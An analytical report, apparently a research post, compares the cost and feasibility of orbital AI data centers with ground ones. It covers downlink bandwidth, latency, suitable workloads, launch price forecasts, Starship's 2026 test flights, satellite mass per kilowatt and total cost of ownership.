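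Training a very large model in orbit needs 10 Tbps links that work in flight and a low-communication training method that holds up with around 100 learners. Neither exists yet, but neither looks out of reach. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) might help with the training method. At each exchange, its learners share results with only some of the others instead of averaging across all of them. In its tests, models learned about as well as with DiLoCo, or somewhat less well. Exchanges between neighbors suit a grid of satellites well because the data doesn't have to cross the whole network.

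### The delay to users

A radio or laser signal takes about 2 milliseconds to travel straight down from a satellite at 650 km. If the satellite is 10 degrees above the horizon, the signal travels about 2,000 km, which takes 7 milliseconds. These times apply only when the user has a satellite in view, and satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are often out of view.

The satellites in that orbit always fly over places where it is roughly sunrise or sunset. For a user on the equator at noon, the nearest one is a quarter of the way around the world. The signal travels about 11,000 km through relay satellites, which takes 37 milliseconds, plus 2 to get down. The worst-case round trip is therefore about 80 milliseconds before equipment delays, the same as a round trip to a data center on another continent through 8,000 km of optical fiber. At a latitude of 50 degrees the orbit is closer, and the one-way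 trip at noon takes about 18 milliseconds in spring or autumn.

The extra 80 milliseconds hardly matter for a chatbot. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to write, and the user waits out the extra delay only once because the tokens arrive in a stream. The delay does matter for systems that must react within a few hundredths of a second, such as a robot steered by a remote model. SpaceX's other planned orbits, tilted 30 degrees from the equator, would bring satellites close to users in the tropics at every hour, but those satellites would spend time in the Earth's shadow.

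### Getting data up and down

NASA's TBIRD experiment sent 200 Gbps by laser from low orbit to the ground in 2023. The average is far lower, because a satellite can reach a given ground station only part of the time and clouds block lasers. Turyshev multiplies the losses together:

average rate = peak rate × share of time a station is in view × chance of clear sky × link efficiency

A link with a peak of 100 Gbps averages 7 Gbps if a station is in view 20% of the time, the sky is clear half the time and efficiency is 70%. If the satellite can choose among four stations with independent weather, the chance that at least one is clear is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the average rises to 13 Gbps. Eight stations raise it only to 13.9 Gbps. But weather systems are large, so nearby stations tend to be cloudy together. With Turyshev's correction, four stations with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6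 independent ones, and the average falls to about 9 Gbps.

Radio gets through cloud, and NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, notes that operators use it widely for that reason. However, it carries less data, and each satellite has to keep to its assigned part of the spectrum. A direct link of either kind can't support a live conversation if the satellite is out of view of its stations most of the time, so interactive services need a relay network such as Starlink to stay in constant contact.

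Whether 10 Gbps is enough depends on the job. Suppose a 120-kilowatt satellite generates a million tokens per second, enough to serve 20,000 people at 50 tokens per second each. A token is about 4 bytes, so the satellite sends down 4 megabytes per second, or 0.03 Gbps. If people send it ten times as much text as they get back, the total in both directions is still only about 0.35 Gbps.

A high-definition video stream takes about 5 megabits per second, roughly 3,000 times as much as text at 50 tokens per second. If those 20,000 people all sent live video for a model to analyze, the satellite would need 100 Gbps around the clock. Generating video would need less bandwidth because each second of footage takes so much computing. If each of 72 chips produced one stream in real time, the satellite would send down 0.36 Gbps, about what the text service needs.

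Turyshev generalizes this into a test based on how much data a job moves to or from Earth for each kilowatt-hour the chips use. With four ground stations and one laser terminal that peaks at 200 Gbps, a 100-kilowatt satellite can move up to 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, while a 10-megawatt cluster sharing one terminal can move only 1.5. The text service above sends down 0.12 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, or moves about 1.3 including uploads from users, so it fits easily on a single satellite but would nearly fill the cluster's one terminal.

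Long training runs also need little communication with the ground once the data is in place. A large model trains on about fifteen trillion tokens of text, or 60 terabytes, which would take half a day to upload at 13 Gbps. Turyshev warns that the initial upload could dominate a training job, which seems right for video but not for text. The model is a terabyte or two, and satellites could pass copies to one another by laser.

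A large fleet needs a large ground network, though. If the 100,000 Starmind satellites needed to supply 12 gigawatts all served text, they would exchange about 35,000 Gbps with Earth. A laser ground station used whenever the sky is clear, assumed to be half the time, would average about 35 Gbps, so the fleet would need around 1,000 stations. Building them would be a big project, though much smaller than building the satellites.

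### Sorting the work

Van Berkel and Forethought both think inference suits orbit better than training, since each request is independent and one satellite can handle it. NSDPI instead names AI training and large simulations as the best near-term uses of orbit, because people run them in batches and don't mind waiting for the result. Training does put little demand on the link to the ground, but NSDPI overlooks the links between satellites, where training is the most demanding job.

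A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so it fits easily in the memory of a 72-chip rack. Van Berkel thinks it takes a handful of racks to serve one today, with several copies running to share the load, and that more efficient chips will soon let a single satellite do it. He finds that inference speed depends mostly on how fast chips can read their own memory, which is the same in orbit as on the ground.

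| Work | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data that satellites collect | yes | cuts what has to come down |
| Chat and other text services | yes, with relays | little data, and delay is tolerable |
| Bulk text jobs, such as summarizing documents | yes | can wait for a ground station |
| Generating images and video | yes | much computing per byte sent |
| Long-running agents | mostly | little text, but files and web pages add up |
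| Fine-tuning a model on one satellite | probably | stays inside the rack |
| Running a model too big for one satellite | maybe | needs fast links to neighbors |
| Training the largest models with DiLoCo | maybe | needs 10 Tbps links and about 100 learners |
| Training the largest models in the usual way | no | links are hundreds of times too slow today |
| Analyzing live video from the ground | no | too much data to send up |
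| Services tied to large databases on Earth | no | constant traffic in both directions |

The oldest use on the list, filtering images in orbit, already works. Li and colleagues describe how the European Space Agency's Φsat-1 satellite used a small AI model to discard cloudy images before sending the rest down. As with the Three-Body satellites, though, this involves too little computing to take much load off power grids.

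Li and colleagues expect near-term systems to be hybrids, with satellites handling urgent work and work that reduces the data sent to the ground, while training, testing and long-term storage stay on the ground. They also point out that, unlike servers, satellites aren't interchangeable. Each has its own temperature, battery charge and schedule of contacts with the ground, so software has to account for all three when it assigns a job. A tight cluster in constant sunlight would avoid some of this, because its satellites keep the same neighbors and stay in contact with each other.

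Long-running agents, AI systems that work on a task for hours with little supervision, suit orbit fairly well because communication delays add little to the total time. An agent that makes a thousand requests to computers on Earth, at 80 milliseconds each, loses only 80 seconds. It can also run its code on board, since Nvidia's orbital rack has 36 ordinary processors alongside its AI chips. But if 20,000 agents each opened a 2-megabyte web page every 10 seconds, the satellite would need 32 Gbps, more than one laser terminal averages. A server on the ground could first strip each page down to its text, cutting the traffic roughly a hundredfold.

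Agents that do AI research would matter most in a takeoff. They can read, write code and plan experiments from orbit, but their experiments are often training runs. A satellite could run the small ones alongside the agent that designed them. The largest would have to run in a data center on the ground, at least until links between satellites are about a hundred times faster than now.

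## Launch price and mass per kilowatt

An orbital data center has to reach orbit before it can do any of this work. What its owner spends on launch for each kilowatt is the product of two numbers:

launch spending per kilowatt = launch price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt

Launch cost per kilowatt is the launch price per kilogram times the satellite's mass per kilowatt, so halving either one saves the same amount. A satellite that weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt costs $72,000 per kilowatt to launch at $3,600 per kilogram, and $4,000 at $200 per kilogram. Dividing that cost by the satellite's working life in years gives the launched power price, in dollars per kilowatt per year, which you can compare with an annual electricity bill.

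### Which rocket, and whose price

Published figures for today's launch price differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they describe different rockets. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google use $3,600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, which reuses its booster (the first stage) but not its upper stage. Their forecast, however, starts from about $1,800, the inflation-adjusted price of the larger Falcon Heavy. Turyshev's cost comparison uses a Falcon 9 price that works out to about $3,400. Forethought gives roughly $1,500 without naming a rocket, but that is much closer to Falcon Heavy's price than to Falcon 9's.

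The Falcon figures are what customers pay, and SpaceX's own cost is lower. Google's team cites estimates that SpaceX keeps as much as 75% of the price. At that margin, a kilogram launched for $3,600 would cost SpaceX $900, so SpaceX could launch its own data centers for a quarter of what Google or Starcloud would pay. Because 75% is the highest estimate, the real gap is probably smaller.

These prices also assume a full load and an orbit that is easy to reach. A rocket launched eastward gains speed from Earth's rotation, but one bound for a dawn-dusk orbit can't use this because it flies close to the poles and slightly westward. Climbing to 650 km takes more fuel as well. The same rocket therefore carries less to a dawn-dusk orbit, so each kilogram costs more. Satellites with bulky folded panels may also fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

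### Google's learning curve

A learning curve describes an industry in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, cost customers at least $30,000 per kilogram. Falcon Heavy brought the price down to about $1,800, by which time SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total. Google's team fits a fall of about 20% per doubling to this history, which gives

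price = $1,800 × 0.8^(number of doublings since 400 tonnes).

Reaching $200 requires cutting the price to a ninth, which takes 9.85 doublings. Starting from 400 tonnes, that comes to about 370,000 tonnes. If each flight of the much larger Starship carries 200 tonnes, this would take about 1,800 flights, or about 180 a year until 2035. The team calculates that 104,000 tonnes would be enough to reach $300.

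The forecast is very sensitive to the learning rate, which the team estimates at 18% to 24%, depending on where it starts the curve and whose price data it uses. Starting from the same 400 tonnes, the price would reach $200 after about 100,000 tonnes at a 24% rate and about 860,000 tonnes at 18%, so the number of Starship flights needed could range from about 500 to 4,300.

Prices also already seem to be higher than the curve predicts. Forethought says SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. At 575 kilograms each, they would weigh about 1,400 tonnes, so the total mass launched has more than quadrupled since Falcon Heavy's first flight. By the curve, the price should have fallen to $1,100 or less, well below any of the current figures above.

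In Google's data, launch prices fell most when SpaceX introduced a new rocket, first Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy. The forecast therefore depends mostly on Starship bringing another drop, and Google's team thinks $200/kg is unlikely without a rocket like Starship. The team points out that solar panels kept up a 20% learning rate for more than 40 years. But many manufacturers compete to sell solar panels, while SpaceX dominates launch.

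### What reuse would save

The other way to forecast launch costs is to add up what a flight would cost. Forethought assumes a Starship costs $90 million to build. Its figures imply $60 million for the booster (Super Heavy) and $30 million for the upper stage (Ship). Operations and repairs add $5 million per flight at first and less as SpaceX gains experience. A Ship that returns carries less cargo because it needs fins and landing fuel.

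| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg | Price per kg at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 t | $475 | $1,900 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 t | $228 | $910 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 t | $93 | $370 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 t | $51 | $200 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 t | $32 | $130 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 t | $19 | $77 |

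The last column shows Forethought's costs with the highest margin that Google's team cites. For comparison, Forethought says a Falcon 9 booster typically flies about 15 times, and the record is 33.

Google's team estimates that launch would cost about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, at most $60 if each rocket flies ten times and at most $15 if it flies a hundred times. The ten-flight estimate is lower than Forethought's mostly because Google's team assumes a future Starship that carries 200 tonnes. With that payload, Forethought's $14 million flight would cost $70 per kilogram.

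The more often a rocket flies, the more its cost per flight depends on repairs. In Forethought's estimate, operations and repairs make up more than half of the cost per flight for a rocket that flies 25 times. Google's team assumes that repairs after each flight cost about 1% of the rocket's build cost. Changing that to 15% raises its estimate for a hundred flights from $15 per kilogram to $38. On Forethought's figures, every extra $10 million of repairs per flight would add $67 per kilogram, so a Ship that needed a new heat shield after each flight might never get close to $93 per kilogram.

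Propellant and ground operations set a floor on the launch price. Forethought estimates that they cost about $2 million per flight, or $13 per kilogram with 150 tonnes on board. Google's team estimates about $8 per kilogram for propellant alone. In Starcloud's white paper, Feilden and colleagues come fairly close to these floors. They expect rockets that carry 100 tonnes for $5 million in the long term. They give this as about $30 per kilogram, but $5 million divided by 100 tonnes is $50 per kilogram.

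### Why a cheap rocket may not mean a cheap launch

A company with no close competitor can charge up to the price of its customers' next-best option. If the alternative is a rival rocket at $1,500 per kilogram, SpaceX can charge $1,200 even if its own cost is $93. SpaceX has already done this with Falcon 9, where margins of up to 75% mean it has kept much of what it saved by reusing boosters. Google's team allows for this in its forecast, which turns a cost of $60 per kilogram into a price of just under $250.

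Google's team expects competitors such as Blue Origin to reduce these margins. SpaceX also has a reason to cut prices, because it needs far more cargo than it has now to keep a large Starship fleet busy. The team doubts that the mass launched can keep growing fast unless companies other than SpaceX also build large constellations.

But SpaceX is also building Starmind, so a cheap launch for Google or Starcloud would help a rival. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only seller of cheap heavy launches for several years once Starship is fully reusable, and thinks it might use that time to lock in the orbital data center market, even at an initial loss. Orbit would then be affordable for SpaceX well before anyone else. While flights are scarce, though, each Starmind launch would cost SpaceX more than the bare cost of the flight, since it would replace a Starlink launch or a paying customer's.

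### Where Starship stands

Starship flew four times in 2026. The first, on May 22, introduced the third version of the rocket, according to *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13* (Wall, 2026).

| Flight | Date in 2026 | Satellites released | Ship | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | – | suborbital | hit the sea hard after four engines failed to relight |
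| 13 | July | 20, suborbital | soft splashdown | hit the sea hard after five engines failed to relight |
| 14 | September 28 | 26, in orbit | lost an engine, came down early | controlled splashdown |
| 15 | November 13 | 26, in orbit | caught at the launch tower | aborted its return and blew up over the sea |

Starship Flight 13 released its satellites on a path back into the atmosphere, where they burned up as planned, according to The Tribune's *SpaceX launches 13th Starship test, briefly deploys first upgraded Starlinks*. Flight 14 was the first to reach orbit, but the Ship lost one of its six engines on the way up, and controllers cut the mission from about ten hours to three, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Starship Reaches Orbit for the First Time*.

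On Flight 15, the Ship circled Earth 14 times and returned to the Texas launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower caught it. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before but never a Ship, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages on one mission.

These flights carried far less than the payload used in the cost estimates. If each of the new Starlinks weighs about 2 tonnes, 26 of them weigh 52 tonnes, about a third of the 150 tonnes in Forethought's table. Spreading the $95 million cost of a throwaway flight over 52 tonnes gives about $1,800 per kilogram, the same as Falcon Heavy's price. All the satellites Starship has put in orbit belong to SpaceX, so these flights don't show what a customer would pay.

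SpaceX has reused two boosters, months after their earlier flights, but no Ship has flown twice, according to Xataka's *SpaceX ha hecho historia con el vuelo 14 y 15 de Starship* (2026). Those boosters were older models. SpaceX hasn't yet reflown a third-version booster, according to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*, and it recovered none of the four it launched in 2026. The booster lost on Flight 15 stopped its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*.

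The booster problems matter more for cost than the catch of the Ship. Forethought estimates that reusing the Ship ten times but losing every booster would cost about $450 per kilogram, barely less than reusing nothing. Reusing only the booster would cut the cost to $228. In May, Forethought thought $250 looked achievable within one to two years, a price its table reaches with booster reuse alone. But boosters have performed worse than any other part in the flights since then.

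The heat shield has gone better. It has to survive more than 1,400 °C during reentry without needing expensive repairs, and Musk has called it the biggest remaining problem. Flight 13's Ship survived reentry with little visible damage. For Flight 15, SpaceX added attachments where tiles were most likely to fall off and used curved tiles to reduce heating in the gaps between tiles. Cameras on some of the newly released satellites photographed the shield before the Ship came down.

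After inspecting the recovered Ship, Musk said that its tiles and engines were in generally good condition and that it could fly again within weeks, according to Soha's *Viral khoảnh khắc tỷ phú Elon Musk hóa 'Iron Man đời thực'* (2026). He added that SpaceX still has many problems to solve before a Ship can fly again almost immediately, as an airliner does. This is a better result than Forethought could report in May, but it is Musk's own assessment of one vehicle. Xataka reports that SpaceX will probably fly a different Ship next. By December 1, neither SpaceX nor the US aviation regulator had announced a date for Flight 16, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026).

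SpaceX officials told journalists that their factory can now build a Ship every two weeks and a booster every four, according to Yeni Şafak's *SpaceX catches Starship with robotic arms after orbital flight*. Without reusing boosters, SpaceX could launch about 13 times a year, far short of the 180 launches a year in Google's forecast. Yeni Şafak lists refuelling in orbit among Starship's unsolved problems, but this shouldn't delay satellites in low orbit because only trips to the Moon and Mars need it.

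Falcon 9 offers a rough guide to how long routine reuse might take. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, and no booster flew ten times until 2021. If Ships took as long after the first catch, one would reach ten flights in 2032. SpaceX has more experience now, which could speed up progress, but a Ship returning from orbit travels much faster than a returning booster and takes far more heat. Forethought's two scenarios have Starship reaching rapid reuse in 2027 or in mid-2030. The earlier date looks too optimistic for a rocket whose current version has never flown the same stage twice, though SpaceX might reach a lower price sooner by reusing boosters well and Ships only a few times.

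### Rival rockets

In May, Forethought judged that Starship's closest competitors were three to five years behind it. Blue Origin's New Glenn landed its first booster in November 2025 and can carry 45 tonnes to low orbit. The company has announced a larger version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, perhaps in 2027.

New Glenn discards its upper stage. Blue Origin studied a reusable one from 2021 to 2025 but shelved the project. Even if each discarded stage cost only $15 million, half of what Forethought's figures imply for Starship's, it would add about $330 per kilogram to the cost of launching a 45-tonne payload. Blue Origin may therefore struggle to launch Project Sunrise's satellites cheaply, and competition from New Glenn seems unlikely to push Starship's price much below several hundred dollars per kilogram.

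China's Long March 9 would match Starship more closely, with a planned payload of 150 tonnes, but Forethought doesn't expect it to fly before 2030 to 2033. The European, Japanese and Indian space agencies are not developing anything comparable. So for the next several years, what Google or Starcloud pays per kilogram will probably depend as much on SpaceX's pricing as on its engineering.

### How much a kilowatt weighs

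Estimates of mass per kilowatt vary even more than price estimates, partly because some are based on the power that new solar panels produce and others on the smaller amount that reaches the chips. In the table, "derived" marks figures calculated from published numbers.

| Design | kg per kW | Power counted | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud station, everything in one launch | 2.5 | chips | derived: 100 t ÷ 40 MW |
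| Starcloud station, panels and radiators launched separately | 5 | chips | derived: 200 t ÷ 40 MW |
| Combined panels (Gaalema and colleagues) | about 9 | chips | derived: 150 t ÷ 16 MW |
| Musk's claim | 10 | chips | claimed: 100 kW per tonne |
| Starmind, June version | about 17 | chips, on average | derived: about 2 t ÷ 120 kW |
| Starlink v2 mini | about 20 | new solar panels | derived: 575 kg ÷ 28 kW |
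| Starmind, June power at the reported mass limit | 33 | chips, on average | derived: 4 t ÷ 120 kW |
| Starlink v1 | 37 | new solar panels | derived: 260 kg ÷ 7 kW |
| Forethought, slow scenario | about 41 | chips | derived: 1,095 launches × 150 t ÷ 4 GW |
| Turyshev, reference cluster | about 49 | chips | published, within a range of 34 to 59 |

Starcloud has two rows because its white paper is ambiguous about what one launch carries. In the cost table, a single launch carries the computing, panels and radiators for 40 megawatts. In the section on launch, the computing alone fills a 100-tonne rocket, and the panels and radiators need a similar number of additional launches. In either version, a 120-kilowatt rack and its share of the container could weigh at most 300 kilograms, whereas a rack of that power on the ground weighs more than a tonne.

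Solar arrays alone seem too heavy for the lowest mass estimates to be right. Forethought estimates that the array on SpaceX's newest Starlinks weighs about 11 kilograms per kilowatt when new, or 17.6 if it is sized to still deliver a full kilowatt after five years of wear. A stripped-down array would weigh 5.3 when new and 8.4 with the same allowance. Even this lighter array would weigh more per kilowatt than Starcloud's entire data center. Musk's figure of 10 kilograms would leave about 5 for the chips, radiators, thrusters and structure, but only if SpaceX built the lighter array and accepted that its power would fall as it wore.

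Forethought's figure of 41 kilograms per kilowatt comes from a scenario in which Starship makes 1,095 flights in 2031 and delivers about 4 gigawatts. The calculation uses 150 tonnes per flight, the payload of a fully reusable Starship in Forethought's cost table. Forethought separately estimates that 145 launches a year would carry about half a gigawatt. That works out to about 43 kilograms per kilowatt, so the two estimates are consistent.

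Turyshev's figure is the most detailed. It is based on a cluster of 20 computing satellites of 100 kilowatts each and four more that handle traffic with the ground. Panels, batteries and radiators come to 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. Structure, thrusters, chip packaging and other fixed parts add 15, and the four traffic satellites and shared network equipment add about 5. The range is so wide partly because nobody has flown the light radiators that some designs assume.

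Starlink is the only design in the table that has flown in large numbers. A Starlink satellite carries antennas that a data center could mostly do without, but it has no racks of AI chips and much less heat to shed. The first generation of orbital data centers will probably fall between Starmind's 17 and Turyshev's 49, and SpaceX would have to meet its own targets on its first try to reach the low end.

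### The launched power price

Google's team bases its estimate on the Starlink v2 mini, a 575-kilogram satellite. Independent observers estimate that its solar panels cover about 105 square meters. Silicon panels produce 270 watts per square meter in orbit, so the satellite generates about 28 kilowatts and has a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $4,060 per kilowatt, or about $810 a year over five years. At today's price of $3,600 per kilogram, the team puts the annual cost at $14,700 per kilowatt.

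The next table repeats the calculation for the other masses, again with a five-year life. The last column shows how low the launch price would have to fall for each design to match Google's $810.

| Mass per kW | At $3,600 per kg | At $200 per kg | At $100 per kg | Launch price that gives $810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg | $1,800 | $100 | $50 | $1,620 |
| 5 kg | $3,600 | $200 | $100 | $810 |
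| 10 kg | $7,200 | $400 | $200 | $405 |
| 20 kg (Starlink v2 mini) | $14,700 | $810 | $410 | $200 |
| 33 kg | $24,000 | $1,330 | $670 | $120 |
| 41 kg | $29,500 | $1,640 | $820 | $99 |
| 49 kg | $35,300 | $1,960 | $980 | $83 |

Google's team concludes that its launch cost of $810 per kilowatt per year could be roughly comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that US data centers spend on power. That holds if the satellite is as light per kilowatt as a Starlink, or if it competes with expensive power. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt and $200 per kilogram, launch would cost nearly three times as much as electricity costs at the cheapest sites on the ground, and the owner would still have to buy the satellite.

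The $810 is also per kilowatt generated at the solar panels. Starmind's June version runs 120 kilowatts of chips from a 150-kilowatt array, and at that ratio $810 becomes about $1,000 per kilowatt delivered to the chips. Google's team publishes much higher figures for older communications satellites, up to $7,500 for OneWeb's, but the designers of those satellites had little reason to save weight per kilowatt, so the figures are a poor guide to data centers.

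Doubling a satellite's life lowers its launched power price as much as halving its mass. Iridium's satellites weigh 430 kilograms per kilowatt, more than twice as much as OneWeb's. Yet at $200 per kilogram their launched power price is slightly lower, at $6,900 per kilowatt per year, because they last 12.5 years instead of five. Feilden and colleagues spread Starcloud's costs over ten years, which halves the price at any given mass compared with a five-year life. Over ten years, the operator would have to run old chips or replace them in orbit.

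Who owns the rocket could matter more than any of these choices. Suppose each Starship stage flies ten times and a data center satellite weighs 33 kilograms per kilowatt. If SpaceX launched its own satellite at a cost of $93 per kilogram, the launched power price would be about $620 per kilowatt per year, close to the cheapest electricity on the ground. A customer charged a 75% margin on the same rocket would pay about $2,500.

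## Total cost against a data center on the ground

The launched power price covers only the trip to orbit. A company also has to buy the chips, a satellite in orbit or a building on the ground, and replacements for whatever breaks. The chips cost more than everything else combined and cost the same in either place, which limits how much orbit can save.

### How much free sunlight can save

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center full of Nvidia racks has a total cost of ownership of $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. This includes running costs and the cost of construction spread over the life of the equipment. Servers, meaning the chips and the machines that hold them, make up 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

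Everything else costs about $3.4 billion a year, so moving to orbit could cut the total by at most 40%, and only if the satellites, rockets and radiators were free. Sunlight would replace only the energy bill, which Van Berkel puts at about $0.6 billion a year for a 1-gigawatt data center, or 7% of Epoch's total.

A satellite also needs no grid transformers or backup generators, but it needs its own power electronics, solar array and radiators. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the spending for a data center on the ground, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling only about 4%.

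Van Berkel gives computing hardware a smaller share, 35% to 40%, but he counts only construction costs. Chips last about five years and buildings about 20, so an owner buys several sets of chips for each building. Spreading the midpoints of his cost ranges over those lifetimes and adding running costs raises the share to about 55%, close to Epoch's figure.

Chips are also getting more expensive, which makes the extra cost of building in orbit a smaller share of the total. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost before computing hardware at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. With chips at $25.60 per watt, the figure Forethought uses, an orbital data center would cost 2.4 times as much as one on the ground. Futurum says Nvidia's guidance for its next systems points toward $100 per watt, and at that price the ratio drops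 to 1.5, though the difference is still $58 per watt.

### What the published comparisons count

The largest estimated saving by far is in Starcloud's white paper. In it, Feilden and colleagues estimate that 40 megawatts of computing for ten years would cost $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground. The ground total is $140 million for electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 million for backup power and $7 million for running the cooling. The orbital total is $5 million for one launch, $2 million for the solar array and $1.2 million for launching radiation shielding. They leave the chips and the enclosure out of both totals because they assume these cost about the same in both places.

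Even if all those figures were right, the saving of $159 million would be only about 8% of the cost of the chips. At Forethought's price, 40 megawatts of chips cost about $1 billion, and ten years would take two sets. The saving also depends on the data center weighing 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt. If it weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, like a Starlink satellite, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost $160 million and wipe out the saving.

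Google's team compares a launched power price of $810 per kilowatt per year with US electricity bills of $570 to $3,000. Harper, in *The $200/kg Threshold*, points out that the team says this isn't a complete cost comparison. It leaves out the price of the satellite and the price of the building on the ground. On Forethought's figures, a solar array like Starlink's would add about $240 per kilowatt per year to the orbital figure, not counting radiators, thrusters or lasers.

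Forethought includes much more in its estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years. It assumes the chips cost $25.6 billion in all six of its scenarios, almost exactly what Epoch's 60% comes to over five years.

| Scenario | Total over five years | Everything except chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
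| Ground, off-grid solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

An orbital data center costs 5% less than one on the ground powered by solar with gas backup, the cheapest ground option, if launch costs $100 per kilogram, and 18% less at $50. The cheaper orbital scenarios also assume lighter satellites.

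Forethought's list of orbital costs doesn't include ground stations. A 12-gigawatt fleet serving text would need around 1,000 laser stations, or about 80 per gigawatt. Turyshev puts the cost of an optical site at $5 million to $50 million, or $0.4 billion to $4 billion per gigawatt. The high end is more than twice what building in orbit saves at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. A company that already owns a relay network, as SpaceX does, could spend less.

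Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis. They estimate that a data center costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, so orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much today. They expect the ratio to fall to about 1.5 over the next decade.

Launch makes up only about a fifth of the estimated total cost in orbit. Chips make up about half, or at least $330 million per megawatt, which is more than the entire estimate for a data center on the ground. The orbital operator must therefore be buying far more chips for the same capacity, probably because working chips are lost when their satellite fails. Even with free launch, orbit would cost at least twice as much as the ground, so the cost ratio depends heavily on how often satellites fail.

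The realistic scenario assumes that launch prices fall by 67% and satellites weigh half as much. An orbital data center then costs 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if the failure rate is 30%, 1.6 times at 20% and 1.5 times at 10%. With full Starship economics and larger satellites, the ratio is 1.2 at a 10% failure rate and 1.1 at 5%.

The four comparisons are easier to judge in the same unit. The table gives dollars per kilowatt per year.

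| Comparison | Orbit | Ground | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feilden and colleagues | $20 | $420 | chips, satellite structure, failures |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $810 | $570 to $3,000 | chips, satellite, building |
| Forethought | $6,100 to $9,600 | $7,400 to $8,500 | ground stations, loss of whole satellites |
| Elbert and colleagues | $33,000 to $37,500 | $11,500 to $15,000 | – |

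Epoch estimates that a data center on the ground costs $8,500 in the same unit. Forethought's figures for the ground are close to that, and Elbert and colleagues' are well above it.

Turyshev gives a condition that orbit has to meet instead of a total. He leaves out the chips because both sides buy them:

(launch price + satellite cost per kg) × kg per kW + links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW

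Infrastructure on the ground (power equipment, cooling and buildings) costs roughly $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that with a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and satellite together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links or operations lowers this limit by $25 per kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the limit.

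This test compares only purchase prices, so it leaves out the electricity bill on the ground, which would favor orbit, and the longer life of a building, which would favor the ground. With van Berkel's energy bill, a 20-year building, a five-year satellite and 10% interest, the limit becomes roughly $170 to $500 per kilogram, and the building's longer life has a larger effect than the free electricity in orbit.

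### Changing one assumption at a time

Forethought's scenarios change several things at once, so they don't show which ones matter most. A simplified version of its $100 scenario separates them:

orbital cost per gigawatt = chips + 1.38 × (launch price × mass + satellite)

Forethought puts the total for a one-gigawatt orbital data center at $35.0 billion, of which chips are $25.6 billion. It adds 38% to all other costs because panels and radiators sit idle when chips fail. Its radiator figures imply a launch mass of about 35 kilograms per kilowatt, which costs $3.5 billion to launch at $100 per kilogram. That leaves about $3.3 billion, or $3.30 per watt, for the satellites without their chips. The launch and satellite figures exclude the 38%, and the split between them is approximate.

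| Change | Orbital cost | Compared with $36.8 billion on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.0 billion | 5% less |
| Launch at $50 per kg | $32.6 billion | 11% less |
| Launch at $250 per kg | $42.2 billion | 15% more |
| Launch at $1,500 per kg | $102.6 billion | 2.8 times as much |
| 17 kg per kW | $32.5 billion | 12% less |
| 49 kg per kW | $36.9 billion | about the same |
| Satellite at $10 per watt | $44.2 billion | 20% more |
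| 5% of chips lost each year | $33.9 billion | 8% less |
| 17% of chips lost each year | $36.5 billion | 1% less |
| 10% of whole satellites lost each year | $44.5 billion | 21% more |

Launch price matters most while it is high. Each extra $100 per kilogram adds about $4.8 billion to the cost of an orbital data center, which breaks even with one on the ground at about $140 per kilogram. Mass matters much less once launch is cheap. Going from Starmind's 17 kilograms per kilowatt to Turyshev's 49 adds $4.4 billion at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, but $11 billion at $250.

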